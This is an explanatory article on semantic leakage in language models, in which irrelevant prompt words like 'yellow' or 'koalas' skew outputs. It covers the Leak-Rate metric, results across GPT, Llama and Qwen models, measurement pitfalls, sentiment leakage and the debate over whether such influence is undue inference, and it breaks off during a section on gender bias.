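# Semantic leakage in language models and the attribute-swap tests that detect it

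## What semantic leakage is

Semantic leakage occurs when the meaning of irrelevant words in a prompt unduly influences the text that a language model writes. In the standard example, GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". American school buses are yellow, but a man's favourite colour is almost no evidence of what his job is. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues described the phenomenon in language models and collected many more cases in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024; published at NAACL 2025).

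Other examples show that many kinds of words can leak. After "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", GPT-4o wrote "eucalyptus leaves", which is what koalas eat. Another prompt described a woman who got cold feet when it was her turn to speak and who stayed at home the next day because she had hurt some part of her body. GPT-4o filled in "ankle", so the literal sense of "cold feet" leaked even though the idiom meant only that she lost her nerve. When the prompt asked for a recipe to cook in a blue pan, GPT-4o suggested blueberry pancakes. A white pan led to chicken alfredo, and peppers, tomatoes and paprika appeared far more often when the pan was red.

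These examples are not equally convincing. The eucalyptus answer looks wrong because people don't eat eucalyptus leaves. "Ankle" is a weaker case, since people often hurt their ankles and a model might well write the word even if the prompt didn't mention cold feet. The "landscape architect" that GPT-4o wrote for a man who likes green is weak for the same reason. Detecting leakage requires knowing what the model writes when the suspect word is absent, so Gonen and colleagues paired every prompt with a control prompt and used the pairs to compute a score, the Leak-Rate, for 13 models.

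### The definition

Gonen and colleagues define semantic leakage as "an undue influence of semantic features from words in the prompt on the generation", where the generation is the text the model produces. Semantic features are aspects of meaning, so leakage differs from plain repetition. If "yellow" in the prompt leads a model to write "school bus driver", the model has not repeated the word, but school buses are associated with the colour, both by readers and in the training text. The concept is the irrelevant word or phrase whose influence is being tested, such as "yellow" or "koalas".

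Gonen and colleagues consider an influence "undue" if the output is more closely related in meaning to the prompt than one would expect in text that people write, so some relation is allowed. Suppose that in ordinary writing one in every few hundred people who like yellow drives a school bus. A model that gave this job to about the same share of people who like yellow would be following the pattern of natural text, but a model that gave it to half of them would be leaking. The standard is hard to apply because nobody has a large sample of human writing that begins with a man's taste for yellow and goes on to his occupation. There is also disagreement about which influences are undue. On one reading, the model is only inferring what it can about the person. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) set out to test this reading in *Guilt by Association*.

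### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lecture slides from Stanford University describe generation as two steps. First, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, called the next-token probability. Then a program draws one token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. The steps repeat until the output is complete. Because of sampling, the same prompt can yield different outputs on different runs.

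The model does not compute the probabilities directly. It first gives each token a score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature, which users can often set. As Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Text Generation*, a temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the tokens that were already likely. A temperature above 1 spreads probability more evenly across tokens. Temperature 0 by convention means always choosing the token with the highest logit.

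The following example uses invented numbers to show leakage at this level. Suppose a model at temperature 1 has only three possible next tokens after "He works as a", and the sentence "He likes yellow" raises the logit of "driver" by 1.5 and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Next token | Logit without the concept | Probability | Logit with the concept | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
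| teacher | 3.0 | 67% | 3.0 | 36% |
| driver | 2.0 | 24% | 3.5 | 59% |
| baker | 1.0 | 9% | 1.0 | 5% |

The concept has raised the probability of "driver" from 24% to 59% at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the same push looks larger because the output changes from always "teacher" to always "driver". A smaller push of 0.5 would leave the output at temperature 0 as "teacher" but still raise the probability of "driver" to 35% at temperature 1. So a concept can shift the probabilities without changing the answer a user sees, and how visible the shift is depends partly on the temperature.

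Models also differ in their training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on requests and suitable replies, and most people who use a chatbot are using an instruction-tuned model. A base model simply continues "His favorite food is", but an instruction-tuned model may treat the fragment as a message that needs a reply. Gonen and colleagues therefore put "Complete the sentence:" in front of such prompts for the GPT models.

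The context is all the text the model uses to compute the next token. It is two short sentences in the yellow example, but in a commercial product it is usually much longer and may include earlier messages, retrieved documents and notes about the user. It often begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions that the product's operator writes and the user normally does not see. Any of this text can affect the probabilities of the next token, even the parts that are irrelevant to the request.

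An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is pictured as an arrow, the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is calculated by multiplying the lists entry by entry, adding the products, and dividing by the lengths of both arrows. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 / 25, or 0.96, which is close to the maximum of 1. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it gives 0 because the arrows are at right angles. A good embedding would place "school bus driver" nearer to "yellow" than it places "teacher", and a program can then check thousands of outputs for leakage without a human reader.

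### Forerunners in psychology and image generation

Psychologists have long known that one word affects how people process the next. In *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971) showed 12 high-school students two strings of letters at a time and asked them to press a "yes" key if both were real words. Some pairs were common associates, such as BREAD and BUTTER or NURSE and DOCTOR. The researchers shuffled the same words to make unassociated pairs, such as BREAD and DOCTOR. The students took an average of 855 milliseconds to press "yes" for associated pairs and 940 for unassociated ones. In a second experiment, with 12 other students and a slightly different task, the gap was 117 milliseconds.

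The effect is called semantic priming, and *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025) confirmed it with 25,163 participants in 19 languages, although its size varied by language. Gonen and colleagues regard priming as closely related to leakage and leave the exact relation to later work. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, cite research by Digutsch and Kosinski that found language models at least as susceptible as people to semantic priming. Leakage differs from the priming in the students' experiment in that the association changes the answer. The association between BREAD and BUTTER changed how fast the students responded, but the correct answer was the same as for BREAD and DOCTOR.

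The closer forerunner is work on image generation. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, studied OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 and already used the phrase "semantic leakage" for what they found. The prompt "a zebra and a street" produced a pedestrian crossing in 10 of 12 images, presumably because the crossing's stripes resemble the animal's and because many countries call it a zebra crossing. When they asked for a zebra and a gravel street, which rarely has crossings, none of the 12 images contained one. "A fish and a gold ingot" produced a golden fish in all 12 images, and "a fish and an ingot" in none. Rassin and colleagues chose their prompts by hand to bring the effect out, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it occurs in everyday use. But the comparison with a minimally different prompt is sound, and Gonen and colleagues later used the same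 method for text.

Better image models have not removed the problem. Ventura, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *DeLeaker*, found that when the newer model FLUX draws a cow and a horse on a farm, the horse's ears and mouth take on the cow's features. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, traced some of these errors to the component that encodes the prompt before drawing starts. In one case, a prompt for a zebra standing near a bus station produced a crosswalk and no animal.

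Leakage is easier to recognise in images than in text. If someone asks for a picture of a horse and the horse has a cow's ears, that one image shows the error. But the prompt "He works as a" has no single right answer, and "school bus driver" is a plausible completion. Detecting leakage in text therefore usually requires finding a pattern across many outputs.

### Why it matters

Whether semantic leakage does any harm depends on the use. When Gonen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a short story about a child named Coral, it set the story in a coastal town called Seaview, with seashells, friendly crabs and playful dolphins. A child named Melody got a violin and a home in Harmonyville. These details harm nobody, and some parents may prefer them. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) notes that leakage can arguably make a text more coherent and need not make it incorrect or harmful. The main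 drawback of the Coral story is its predictability, which matters to a writer who wants something original.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft triage notes, which rank arriving patients by how soon they need care. The intake text says that a man has had chest pain since the morning and that his daughter Joy drove him in. If the name Joy makes the note's description more cheerful or lowers the urgency by one level, the influence is of the same kind as Coral's, and it could dangerously delay his care. It would also be hard to spot. Readers can trace seashells in a story back to the name Coral, but a note marked "standard" instead of "urgent" looks like an ordinary judgement, and "standard" isn't especially close in meaning to "Joy". Triage levels and loan approvals are decision-critical outputs, meaning that they settle or strongly influence how an institution treats a person or spends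 money.

Gonen and colleagues suggest that social bias can also be treated as semantic leakage. If a model completes "She works at the hospital as a" with "nurse" and the same sentence about a man with "doctor", then on this view the concept "she" has leaked into the occupation. Beeker's *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information* quotes Terra Blevins, a co-author of the 2024 paper, who regards such biases as semantic leakage with higher stakes and thinks the underlying mechanism is "likely the same". That is a conjecture about causes, and the yellow example can't establish it. But if she is right, a developer who removes only the well-known stereotypes will leave many other associations in place, including ones nobody has thought to check.

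Anyone who relies on a model's output for such decisions therefore needs to know how to measure an irrelevant word's influence, when that influence is undue rather than a reasonable inference, and what in the model or its training causes it. They also need to know whether the same thing happens with material that is in the context for another purpose, such as a stored note about the user's hobbies. When the output is a decision rather than a story, one can change a single attribute, such as the patient's name, hold everything else fixed and see whether the decision changes. The tester must then distinguish the effect of the name from the variation that sampling produces anyway. Other questions are what such tests have found in medicine, hiring and lending, and how large an effect a hospital or a bank should be willing to accept.

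## Measuring leakage against a control prompt

Gonen and colleagues compute the Leak-Rate in six steps:

1. Choose a concept, such as "koalas".
2. Write a control prompt that lacks the concept: "His favorite food is".
3. Write a test prompt that adds it: "He likes koalas. His favorite food is".
4. Run both prompts and compute how similar in meaning each output is to the concept.
5. Give the pair a score of 1 if the test output is closer to the concept, 0 if the control output is closer, and 0.5 if they are equally close.
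6. Average the scores over all pairs and express the result as a percentage, the Leak-Rate.

As a formula, for N pairs:

score = 1 if sim(concept, test) > sim(concept, control)
score = 0 if sim(concept, test) < sim(concept, control)
score = 0.5 if the two similarities are equal

Leak-Rate = 100% × (sum of the scores) / N

Suppose the control prompt yields "pizza" and the test prompt yields "eucalyptus leaves", and their similarities to "koalas" are 0.15 and 0.55 (invented numbers). This pair scores 1 because the test output is more similar to "koalas". If the test output is more similar to the concept in 7 of 10 pairs, less similar in 2 and equally similar in 1, the scores add up to 7.5 and the Leak-Rate is 75%.

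If the concept has no effect, the Leak-Rate should be about 50%. Sometimes the model gives the same answer to both prompts, which is a tie. When the answers differ for unrelated reasons, the test output should be closer to the concept about half the time.

A Leak-Rate of 75% therefore corresponds to leakage in roughly half of the test outputs, not 75% of them. Suppose that a share s of the test outputs leak and always win the comparison, while the remaining pairs split evenly. The Leak-Rate is then s + (1 − s)/2, so s = 2 × Leak-Rate − 1. The conversion is rough because a weak leak can still lose the comparison.

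The result also depends on what the control prompt leaves out. Gonen and colleagues kept most control prompts as short as possible, usually by deleting the whole sentence that contained the concept. In some longer prompts they deleted only a phrase. For example, they shortened "She went on a field trip to the zoo" to "She went on a field trip" and kept the rest of the prompt, about a shirt with a printed picture. Deleting only the phrase isolates the concept better. Deleting the whole sentence "He likes koalas" also removes the information that the man likes an animal, so a general drift towards nature and wildlife could raise the score even if nothing specific to koalas leaked.

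### Leak-Rates of 13 models

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 test prompts by hand, covering concepts such as colours, foods, animals, songs, occupations and idioms. They ran the prompts on three GPT models and ten Llama models, all from 2024 or earlier, at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. They sampled each prompt 10 times at each temperature where possible, giving up to 4,360 test outputs per model. Before scoring, they removed any repetition of the prompt and cut each output after its first full stop.

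They computed similarity in three ways. Two are cosine similarities between embeddings, one using SentenceBERT and the other OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The third, BERTScore, compares the texts token by token and combines the results into one score. The table gives the Leak-Rates, averaged over temperatures and samples. The sizes in the Llama names are in billions of parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. "Chat" and "Instruct" mark instruction-tuned versions.

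| Model | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embedding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.3 | 68.6 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | 70.8 | 61.2 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 70.4 | 85.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8 | 64.9 | 72.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 72.6 | 71.7 | 77.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4 | 65.1 | 73.6 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 71.5 | 65.2 | 78.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9 | 63.2 | 75.9 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 75.4 | 66.8 | 78.2 |
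| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 | 65.9 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 78.1 | 68.8 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6 | 68.1 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 76.3 | 71.2 | 77.3 |

All 39 scores are above 50%. The rough conversion above puts GPT-4o's leakage at about 54% of outputs with BERTScore, 41% with SentenceBERT and 70% with OpenAI's embedding.

These models are now old, but the effect also appears in somewhat newer ones. Chen and colleagues computed Leak-Rates for nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They used 246 concept prompts and averaged the results from SentenceBERT and BERTScore. All nine models scored above 50%, even when the prompt attached the concept to someone other than the subject of the question.

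Gonen and colleagues compared five Llama base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions all had higher leakage scores under all three similarity measures, by between 0.1 and 8.5 points. Gonen and colleagues suggest that tuning may reward answers that seem less generic and more informative, and that leaking answers have this quality.

Part of the gap could also come from the way tuned models reply. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete a sentence, about a third of its replies were conversational. Some restated the prompt, and one objected that horses don't eat food the way humans do. Such replies are close in meaning to the concept without being leaks, so Chen and colleagues gave Gemini a stricter instruction to write only the missing words. Gonen and colleagues removed repeated prompts, but that step would not remove a comment like the one about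 horses.

The Llama models generally had their highest Leak-Rates at temperature 0, probably because more random sampling makes both outputs vary for reasons unrelated to the concept, which pulls the Leak-Rate towards 50%. The GPT models showed no clear trend with temperature. OpenAI's interface returned different outputs on repeated calls even at temperature 0, so Gonen and colleagues were unsure whether the setting worked as expected.

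### Human readers, other languages and longer texts

To check the automatic scores, Gonen and colleagues asked two native English speakers, who did not know the study's purpose, to judge 109 pairs of outputs from GPT-4o and 109 from Llama 3 70B Instruct. For each pair, the annotators saw the concept and chose the output closer to it in meaning, or neither. For the Llama model, their choices gave an average Leak-Rate of 66.7%, which is below all three automatic scores (71.2% to 77.3%) but well above chance.

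Gonen and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of judgements rank all items in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The annotators' tau with each other was 0.68, but their average tau with BERTScore was only 0.39, even after the researchers allowed for people overlooking very small differences in similarity. BERTScore is therefore better suited to averages over many pairs than to deciding whether a particular output leaked.

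Native speakers helped translate the prompts into Chinese and Hebrew, replacing idioms and names that had no equivalent. Gonen and colleagues also made mixed prompts that began in Chinese or Hebrew and ended in English. GPT-4o answered the koala prompt with eucalyptus in all four versions, and its Leak-Rates, based on human annotations, were between 70.6% and 78.4%. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 66.5% in Chinese and 61.5% in the Chinese-English mix, but its Hebrew was too poor to evaluate.

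Longer outputs are harder to score because they mention the concept for legitimate reasons. A story about a child named Coral has to use her name, and a recipe for a blue pan will probably mention the blue pan. Gonen and colleagues therefore deleted the child's name from each story, and phrases such as "blue pan" from each recipe, before computing similarity. For stories about children with 23 different names, GPT-4o's Leak-Rates were 78.7% with BERTScore, 60.9% with SentenceBERT and 76.1% with OpenAI's embedding.

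For recipes the scores were 74.0%, 58.0% and 74.0%, from 10 samples for each of five pan colours. The 58% is weak evidence because it is equivalent to 29 wins in 50 comparisons, and a fair coin would do at least as well about one time in six. The 50 samples also come from only five colours, so they are less informative than 50 different prompts would be.

### Repeated words

A model can get a high Leak-Rate just by repeating the concept. This problem is clearest in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, in which Veronika Smilga tested four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on the original 109 prompts and 720 new ones about colours. Of the new prompts, 330 mention a colour and ask for something else, such as an occupation, and another 330 mention a colour and ask for a colour. The remaining 60 contain a name or expression such as "rose-colored glasses" and ask for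 a colour. She ran all of them at temperature 0.5.

| Model | 109 original prompts, BERTScore | 109 original prompts, SentenceBERT | Colour prompts, BERTScore | Colour prompts, SentenceBERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 69.3 | 77.5 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75.2 | 79.4 | 71.8 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 83.0 | 73.9 | 77.4 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.8 | 80.6 | 73.4 | 66.4 |

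The 3B model has the highest scores on the colour prompts, but Smilga attributes this mostly to its tendency to repeat words. After a sentence about a cake with tangerine orange icing, it described the candles as "tangerine orange" too. On prompts that mention a colour and ask for another, it scored 84.4% with BERTScore, while the 7B model scored 58.4%. Smilga expected these prompts to leak more than prompts that ask for something other than a colour, but they did so only for the 3B model.

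Repeating the concept is sometimes reasonable. After "The house was painted green. She saw a", the 7B model continued with "green house", which may refer to the house in the previous sentence. The pair still counts towards the Leak-Rate. Deleting the concept from every output before scoring would remove such cases, but it could also hide real leaks. In a recipe for a red pan, for example, "red pepper" would lose "red", the word that connects it to the pan.

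A low score can also be misleading. The 0.5B model often gave the same continuation whatever the colour. It had the woman see a tree in the yard whether the house was charcoal black, emerald green, chestnut brown or coral orange. If the control prompt also produces a tree in the yard, every such pair is a tie and the Leak-Rate moves towards 50%. The model then looks resistant to leakage when it is merely insensitive to most of the prompt. This also makes it hard to tell from these scores how leakage depends on model size.

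### The choice of similarity measure

Changing the similarity measure can reverse the ranking of models. On the original 109 prompts, the Qwen 3B model has the highest Leak-Rate of the four models according to BERTScore and the lowest according to SentenceBERT. Similarly, in Gonen and colleagues' results, GPT-4 has the lowest SentenceBERT score of all 13 models but the third-highest score with OpenAI's embedding. With OpenAI's embedding, all three GPT models score above every Llama model. Gonen and colleagues suspect that something in the embedding's training may distort its comparison of the GPT models, but OpenAI has not published how it trained the embedding.

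Leak-Rate depends even more on the choice of embedding model in languages other than English. For GPT-4o's Chinese outputs, SentenceBERT gave a Leak-Rate of 48.9%, which would mean no leakage, while OpenAI's embedding gave 80.8%. Human annotators found leakage in Chinese, so the 48.9% very likely reflects a poor embedding. SentenceBERT had probably learned mostly from English text.

Leak-Rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the prompts and the similarity measure are the same. Smilga notes that her highest SentenceBERT score on the original prompts, 80.6%, exceeds the 71.7% that Gonen and colleagues found for Llama 2 7B Chat. But the two studies used different SentenceBERT embedding models, so the gap doesn't show that Qwen leaks more. The BERTScore comparison, 83.0% against 78.1% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, uses the same underlying model in both studies, but it is weakened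 because the 83.0% comes from the Qwen model that kept repeating the concept.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, measured leakage without embeddings. They showed a second language model two stories and asked which one the first model had written with a particular word in its prompt.

### How often against how far

The Leak-Rate measures how often outputs move towards the concept, but not how far. Two models that each have 7 wins, 2 losses and 1 tie both have a Leak-Rate of 75%, even if one model's winning outputs are closer to the concept than the control outputs by 0.01 and the other's by 0.50. A reader would probably not notice anything odd about the first model's outputs.

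Reporting the average difference between the two similarities, with a margin of error, would separate these cases. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) does something close to this for prompts that tell a model to avoid a concept. It compares how similar the outputs are to the concept with how similar outputs from prompts without the concept are, and gives 95% confidence intervals. The average difference is worth reporting beside the Leak-Rate, although a similarity of 0.4 may mean something different in each embedding.

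Opposite effects can also cancel out. If a concept pulls half of the outputs towards itself and pushes the other half away, the Leak-Rate is 50%, the same as if the concept had no influence. A score near 50% is therefore evidence against a consistent pull towards the concept, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the word.

### How strong the statistical evidence is

Gonen and colleagues report that the Leak-Rates are significantly above 50%, with p < 10^−100. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no leakage. They used a t-test, which compares how far the average is from 50% with the variation among the individual scores, and assumes that those scores are independent. Forty outputs for the koala prompt are not 40 independent pieces of evidence about leakage in general, because if the model associates koalas with eucalyptus, most of them will show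 that leak.

Gonen and colleagues don't say how many scores went into each test, but the p-value makes it fairly clear that they counted repeated samples separately. With one average score for each of the 109 prompts, p could fall below 10^−100 only if nearly all prompts had almost exactly the same Leak-Rate. Treating all 4,360 outputs as independent gives a value that small for the lowest BERTScore result, Llama 2 7B's 66.8%.

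The main finding holds under a stricter calculation that counts each prompt only once, as if the model had answered it a single time. The lowest score in the table, GPT-4's 61.2% with SentenceBERT, is then about 2.4 standard errors above 50% (a p-value of roughly 0.01). A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average. All the other scores are further from 50%, so they are hard to attribute to luck in the choice of prompts.

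Small differences between models are much less certain. With 109 prompts, a single Leak-Rate has a margin of error of up to about 9 points in either direction. Comparing two models on the same prompts can be more precise because prompts that leak easily tend to raise both scores, but the gain in precision depends on the results for individual prompts. The 2.6-point difference between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 on BERTScore could well be chance. The evidence for an effect of instruction tuning is stronger because the effect has the same direction in all five pairs of Llama models.

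Gonen and colleagues chose concepts with strong associations and wrote prompts likely to bring out those associations. Their Leak-Rates describe how models respond to such prompts, so even a perfect significance test would not show how common leakage is in ordinary use. Models may well leak less on a typical chatbot request.

### Leakage of sentiment

An irrelevant sentence can also affect the mood of an output. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, call this expression leakage. One of their control prompts is "Her passion is". The test prompts add a positive, neutral or negative sentence before it, such as "I received a heartfelt compliment from a stranger" or "I lost my keys on the way here". In another example, after a sentence about an angry phone call, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct completed "The painting reveals" with a dark secret about a husband's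 past. After a neutral sentence about a woman checking her watch, it completed the same prompt with a faint message that read "I was here".

Köprü and colleagues wrote 60 samples by hand, each with one control prompt and three test prompts. They also built 200 samples automatically from sentences on the web. They compared outputs with a sentiment classifier rather than embeddings. The classifier estimates the probability that a text is positive, neutral or negative. If the added sentence is negative, the pair scores 1 when the test output has a higher probability of being negative than the control output, and 0 otherwise. The same rule applies to positive sentences, and neutral sentences aren't scored.

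They chose this method partly because they consider comparing a single word's embedding with a whole sentence's ill-defined. The objection has some force, but the Leak-Rate compares the same concept with both outputs, so a distortion that affects both equally cancels out. A distortion that depends on length would not cancel if the test outputs were systematically longer. The classifier avoids this problem but makes other errors. It was trained on Twitter posts, and stories may express sadness differently.

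Köprü and colleagues tested 12 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and all of them leaked sentiment. The rates ranged from 65% to 77% on the hand-made samples and from 61% to 82% on the automatic ones. Negative sentences generally had a stronger effect than positive ones, particularly in base models. This influence is less clearly undue than in the koala example, because a person who continues a text about a bad morning may also keep its mood.

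Köprü and colleagues also computed ordinary semantic leakage for these models, and their results only partly support the finding that instruction tuning increases it. On the automatic samples, five of the six tuned models scored higher than their base versions and one scored the same. On the hand-made samples, two scored higher and four lower. So the pattern in the 2024 Llama results may not hold for other models and prompts.

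Köprü and colleagues tested an obvious remedy by adding an instruction to ignore irrelevant information before each prompt and rerunning the six tuned models. The introduction to their paper says that prompting can reduce expression leakage, especially in tuned models, but the abstract says it cannot. Their measurements, given here in per cent, resolve the contradiction for this instruction.

| Tuned model | Hand-made, no instruction | Hand-made, with instruction | Automatic, no instruction | Automatic, with instruction |
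| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73 | 69 | 80 | 78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67 | 68 | 72 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 60 | 66 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 77 | 77 | 82 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 73 | 73 | 75 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67 | 71 | 69 | 70 |

With the instruction, leakage on the hand-made samples fell in two models, rose in two and stayed the same in two. On the automatic samples it fell in two and rose in four, by as much as 11 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The average over the six models barely changed on the hand-made samples, from 70.3% to 69.7%, and rose from 74.0% to 76.7% on the automatic ones. The instruction did not reliably reduce leakage, so the abstract is more accurate than the introduction. But Köprü and colleagues tried only one wording, on models with at most 8 billion parameters, and a more specific instruction or a more capable model might do better.

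## When an influence counts as undue

Köprü and colleagues tried an instruction to ignore irrelevant information, but such an instruction doesn't specify which information is irrelevant. Gonen and colleagues believe that the cases in their paper are "beyond debate", although they accept that people may disagree about whether leakage is surprising in systems that learn associations. However, there is a serious argument that a man's favourite colour can legitimately affect a model's guess about his job.

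### The inference objection

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's tastes carry some information about their job.
2. A good predictor uses all the information it has.
3. So a good predictor should change its guess about a man's job when it learns that he likes yellow, and the model's shift may be sound inference.

A person's tastes do carry information about them, at least when many are combined. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Facebook Likes and status updates. The predictions correlated with actual income at up to 0.43, so they accounted for up to about 18% of the variation. But a Facebook profile contains many tastes and a good deal of writing, so one favourite colour must be far less informative.

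How far a guess should move depends on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more common the evidence is among people who have the job than among people who don't. Suppose 1 worker in 400 drives a school bus and bus drivers are twice as likely as other workers to prefer yellow (both numbers are invented). The odds that a worker who prefers yellow drives a school bus are then 2:399 instead of 1:399, a probability of about 1 in 200. Bus drivers would have to be about 400 times as likely as other workers to prefer yellow for the job to become more likely than not.

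So the premise about using all the information also counts against the model, because that information includes how common each job is. People give this too little weight too. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeats a test by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which participants read about Jack, whose hobbies include home carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. When told that Jack came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, participants put the probability that he was an engineer at 52% on average. With 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, they put it at 68%. If 52% is right for the first group, Bayes' rule gives about 86% for the second. *CogBias* (2026) calls this error base-rate neglect and cites research in which GPT-4 made it about as often as people do.

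A related error may explain why the answer is a bus driver rather than someone with a more common job. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) studies how models portray political groups. An attribute is representative of a group if it sets the group apart from others, even if few members have it. When the most representative attribute was far from the most probable one, the models exaggerated toward the representative one. Driving a school bus could be representative of people who like yellow in this sense, even though any one of them is very unlikely to have that job.

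Some leaks can't be inferences about a person. Gonen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a prompt about a man who sent out invitations in an envelope of unspecified colour after a woman "gave him the green light" for a project. The model made the envelope bright green, although the idiom contains no information about the envelope's colour. When Llama 2 7B Chat was told that John likes dolphins, it wrote that his father was a marine biologist, which is a fair guess. But when told that John likes tigers, the same model wrote that his father worked "as a tiger in a zoo".

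In *New Ways to Corrupt LLMs*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues instead that models pick up correlations between words rather than correlations in the world. GPT-4o named "Stayin' Alive" by the Bee Gees as a doctor's favourite song, and Marcus thinks doctors probably like the band no more than anyone else does. He has no survey of doctors to support this, but his explanation also accounts for the green envelope and the tiger, which sound inference does not explain.

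### Comparison with real frequencies

The Leak-Rate can't settle the dispute because it compares the test output with a control output, not with the jobs people have. Even the sound predictor in the bus example would score slightly above 50%, or about 50.1% by the rough conversion used earlier, because it would write "school bus driver" a little more often after the sentence about yellow. GPT-4o's lowest score was 70.4%, which seems far too high for sound inference from such slight evidence. But that is a judgement about plausibility, which the Leak-Rate doesn't measure.

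A direct test needs real-world frequencies, which are available for gender and occupation but not for people who like yellow. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, generated by four models, with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. In the median occupation, all the profiles from DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium had the same gender, as did 99% of those from GPT-4 and 89% of those from Gemini 2.5.

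An occupation is informative about gender, so some influence is legitimate here. But the influence is too large, and it is sometimes in the wrong direction. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the generated workers had the gender that is the minority in reality. Women are 23% of American chefs, for example, but all four models made most chefs women. The uniform profiles are partly defensible, because someone who has to guess one truck driver's gender can reasonably choose the more common one every time. But they give a false picture when a designer uses a thousand of them to represent a workforce.

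A model can also infer a difference that doesn't exist. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) showed people abstract art and inkblots and collected the words that came to mind. Two language models then classified people into groups, such as morning people and night people, from the words alone. For these two groups the classifiers were right 51% and 52% of the time, so the groups hardly differed. When GPT-4o mini predicted what each group would write, the classifiers could separate its predictions 80% and 97% of the time. People asked to make the same predictions also exaggerated the difference, but less (72% and 78%). The study tested only two fairly small models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones. Still, a model's confident use of an attribute is poor evidence that the attribute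 is informative.

### Henry's koalas and Michael's food

The inference objection assumes that the model is building up a picture of one person. Chen and colleagues tested this by attaching the concept to someone else. They put each of 246 concepts into three arrangements:

- The same pronoun appears in both sentences: "He likes koalas. His favorite food is".
- The same name appears in both: "Michael likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is".
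- The names differ: "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is".

If leakage came only from a profile of Michael, it should have disappeared when the koalas belonged to Henry, but it stayed above chance in all nine models. Four of the nine leaked more when the names differed, which is about what one would expect if changing the name made no difference, so this doesn't show that mismatched names increase leakage.

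Chen and colleagues show that leakage doesn't require a profile of one person. They conclude that this rules out the profile explanation, but a model might still build a profile when the names match, and this could add to the leakage in some models. The prompts with different names don't rule out all inference either, because a reader might suppose that Henry and Michael are friends or brothers with similar tastes. That would justify only a tiny shift, though, since even Henry's own liking for koalas is almost no evidence of what he eats.

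The controls also limit the result. The appendix describes control prompts that replace "koalas" with a general word such as "animals", but the printed templates omit the first sentence entirely. Without that sentence in the control, part of the shift could come from the mention of any animal, as with the original koala prompt.

One version of the objection still applies after the change of name. A language model predicts text, and writers usually mention things for a reason. If a story mentions Henry's koalas just before Michael's favourite food, the writer may be setting up a joke, and eucalyptus would be a good guess. Gonen and colleagues compare leaking outputs to children's stories. This is a reasonable defence of a base model that continues fiction, but it doesn't justify leakage when a hospital uses a model to process an intake note that mentions the patient's daughter only because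 she drove him in.

### Associative gender bias

Chen and colleagues used the same idea to study gender stereotypes. They collected 124 concepts stereotypically associated with a gender, such as a cosmetics store, a hardware store, ballet and wrestling, and wrote two kinds of prompt about an unspecified person. In the direct condition, the person engages with the concept ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"). In the indirect condition, the concept is only nearby ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). The model had to give the person's likely gender. The control for the indirect condition was "Someone was walking down the street".

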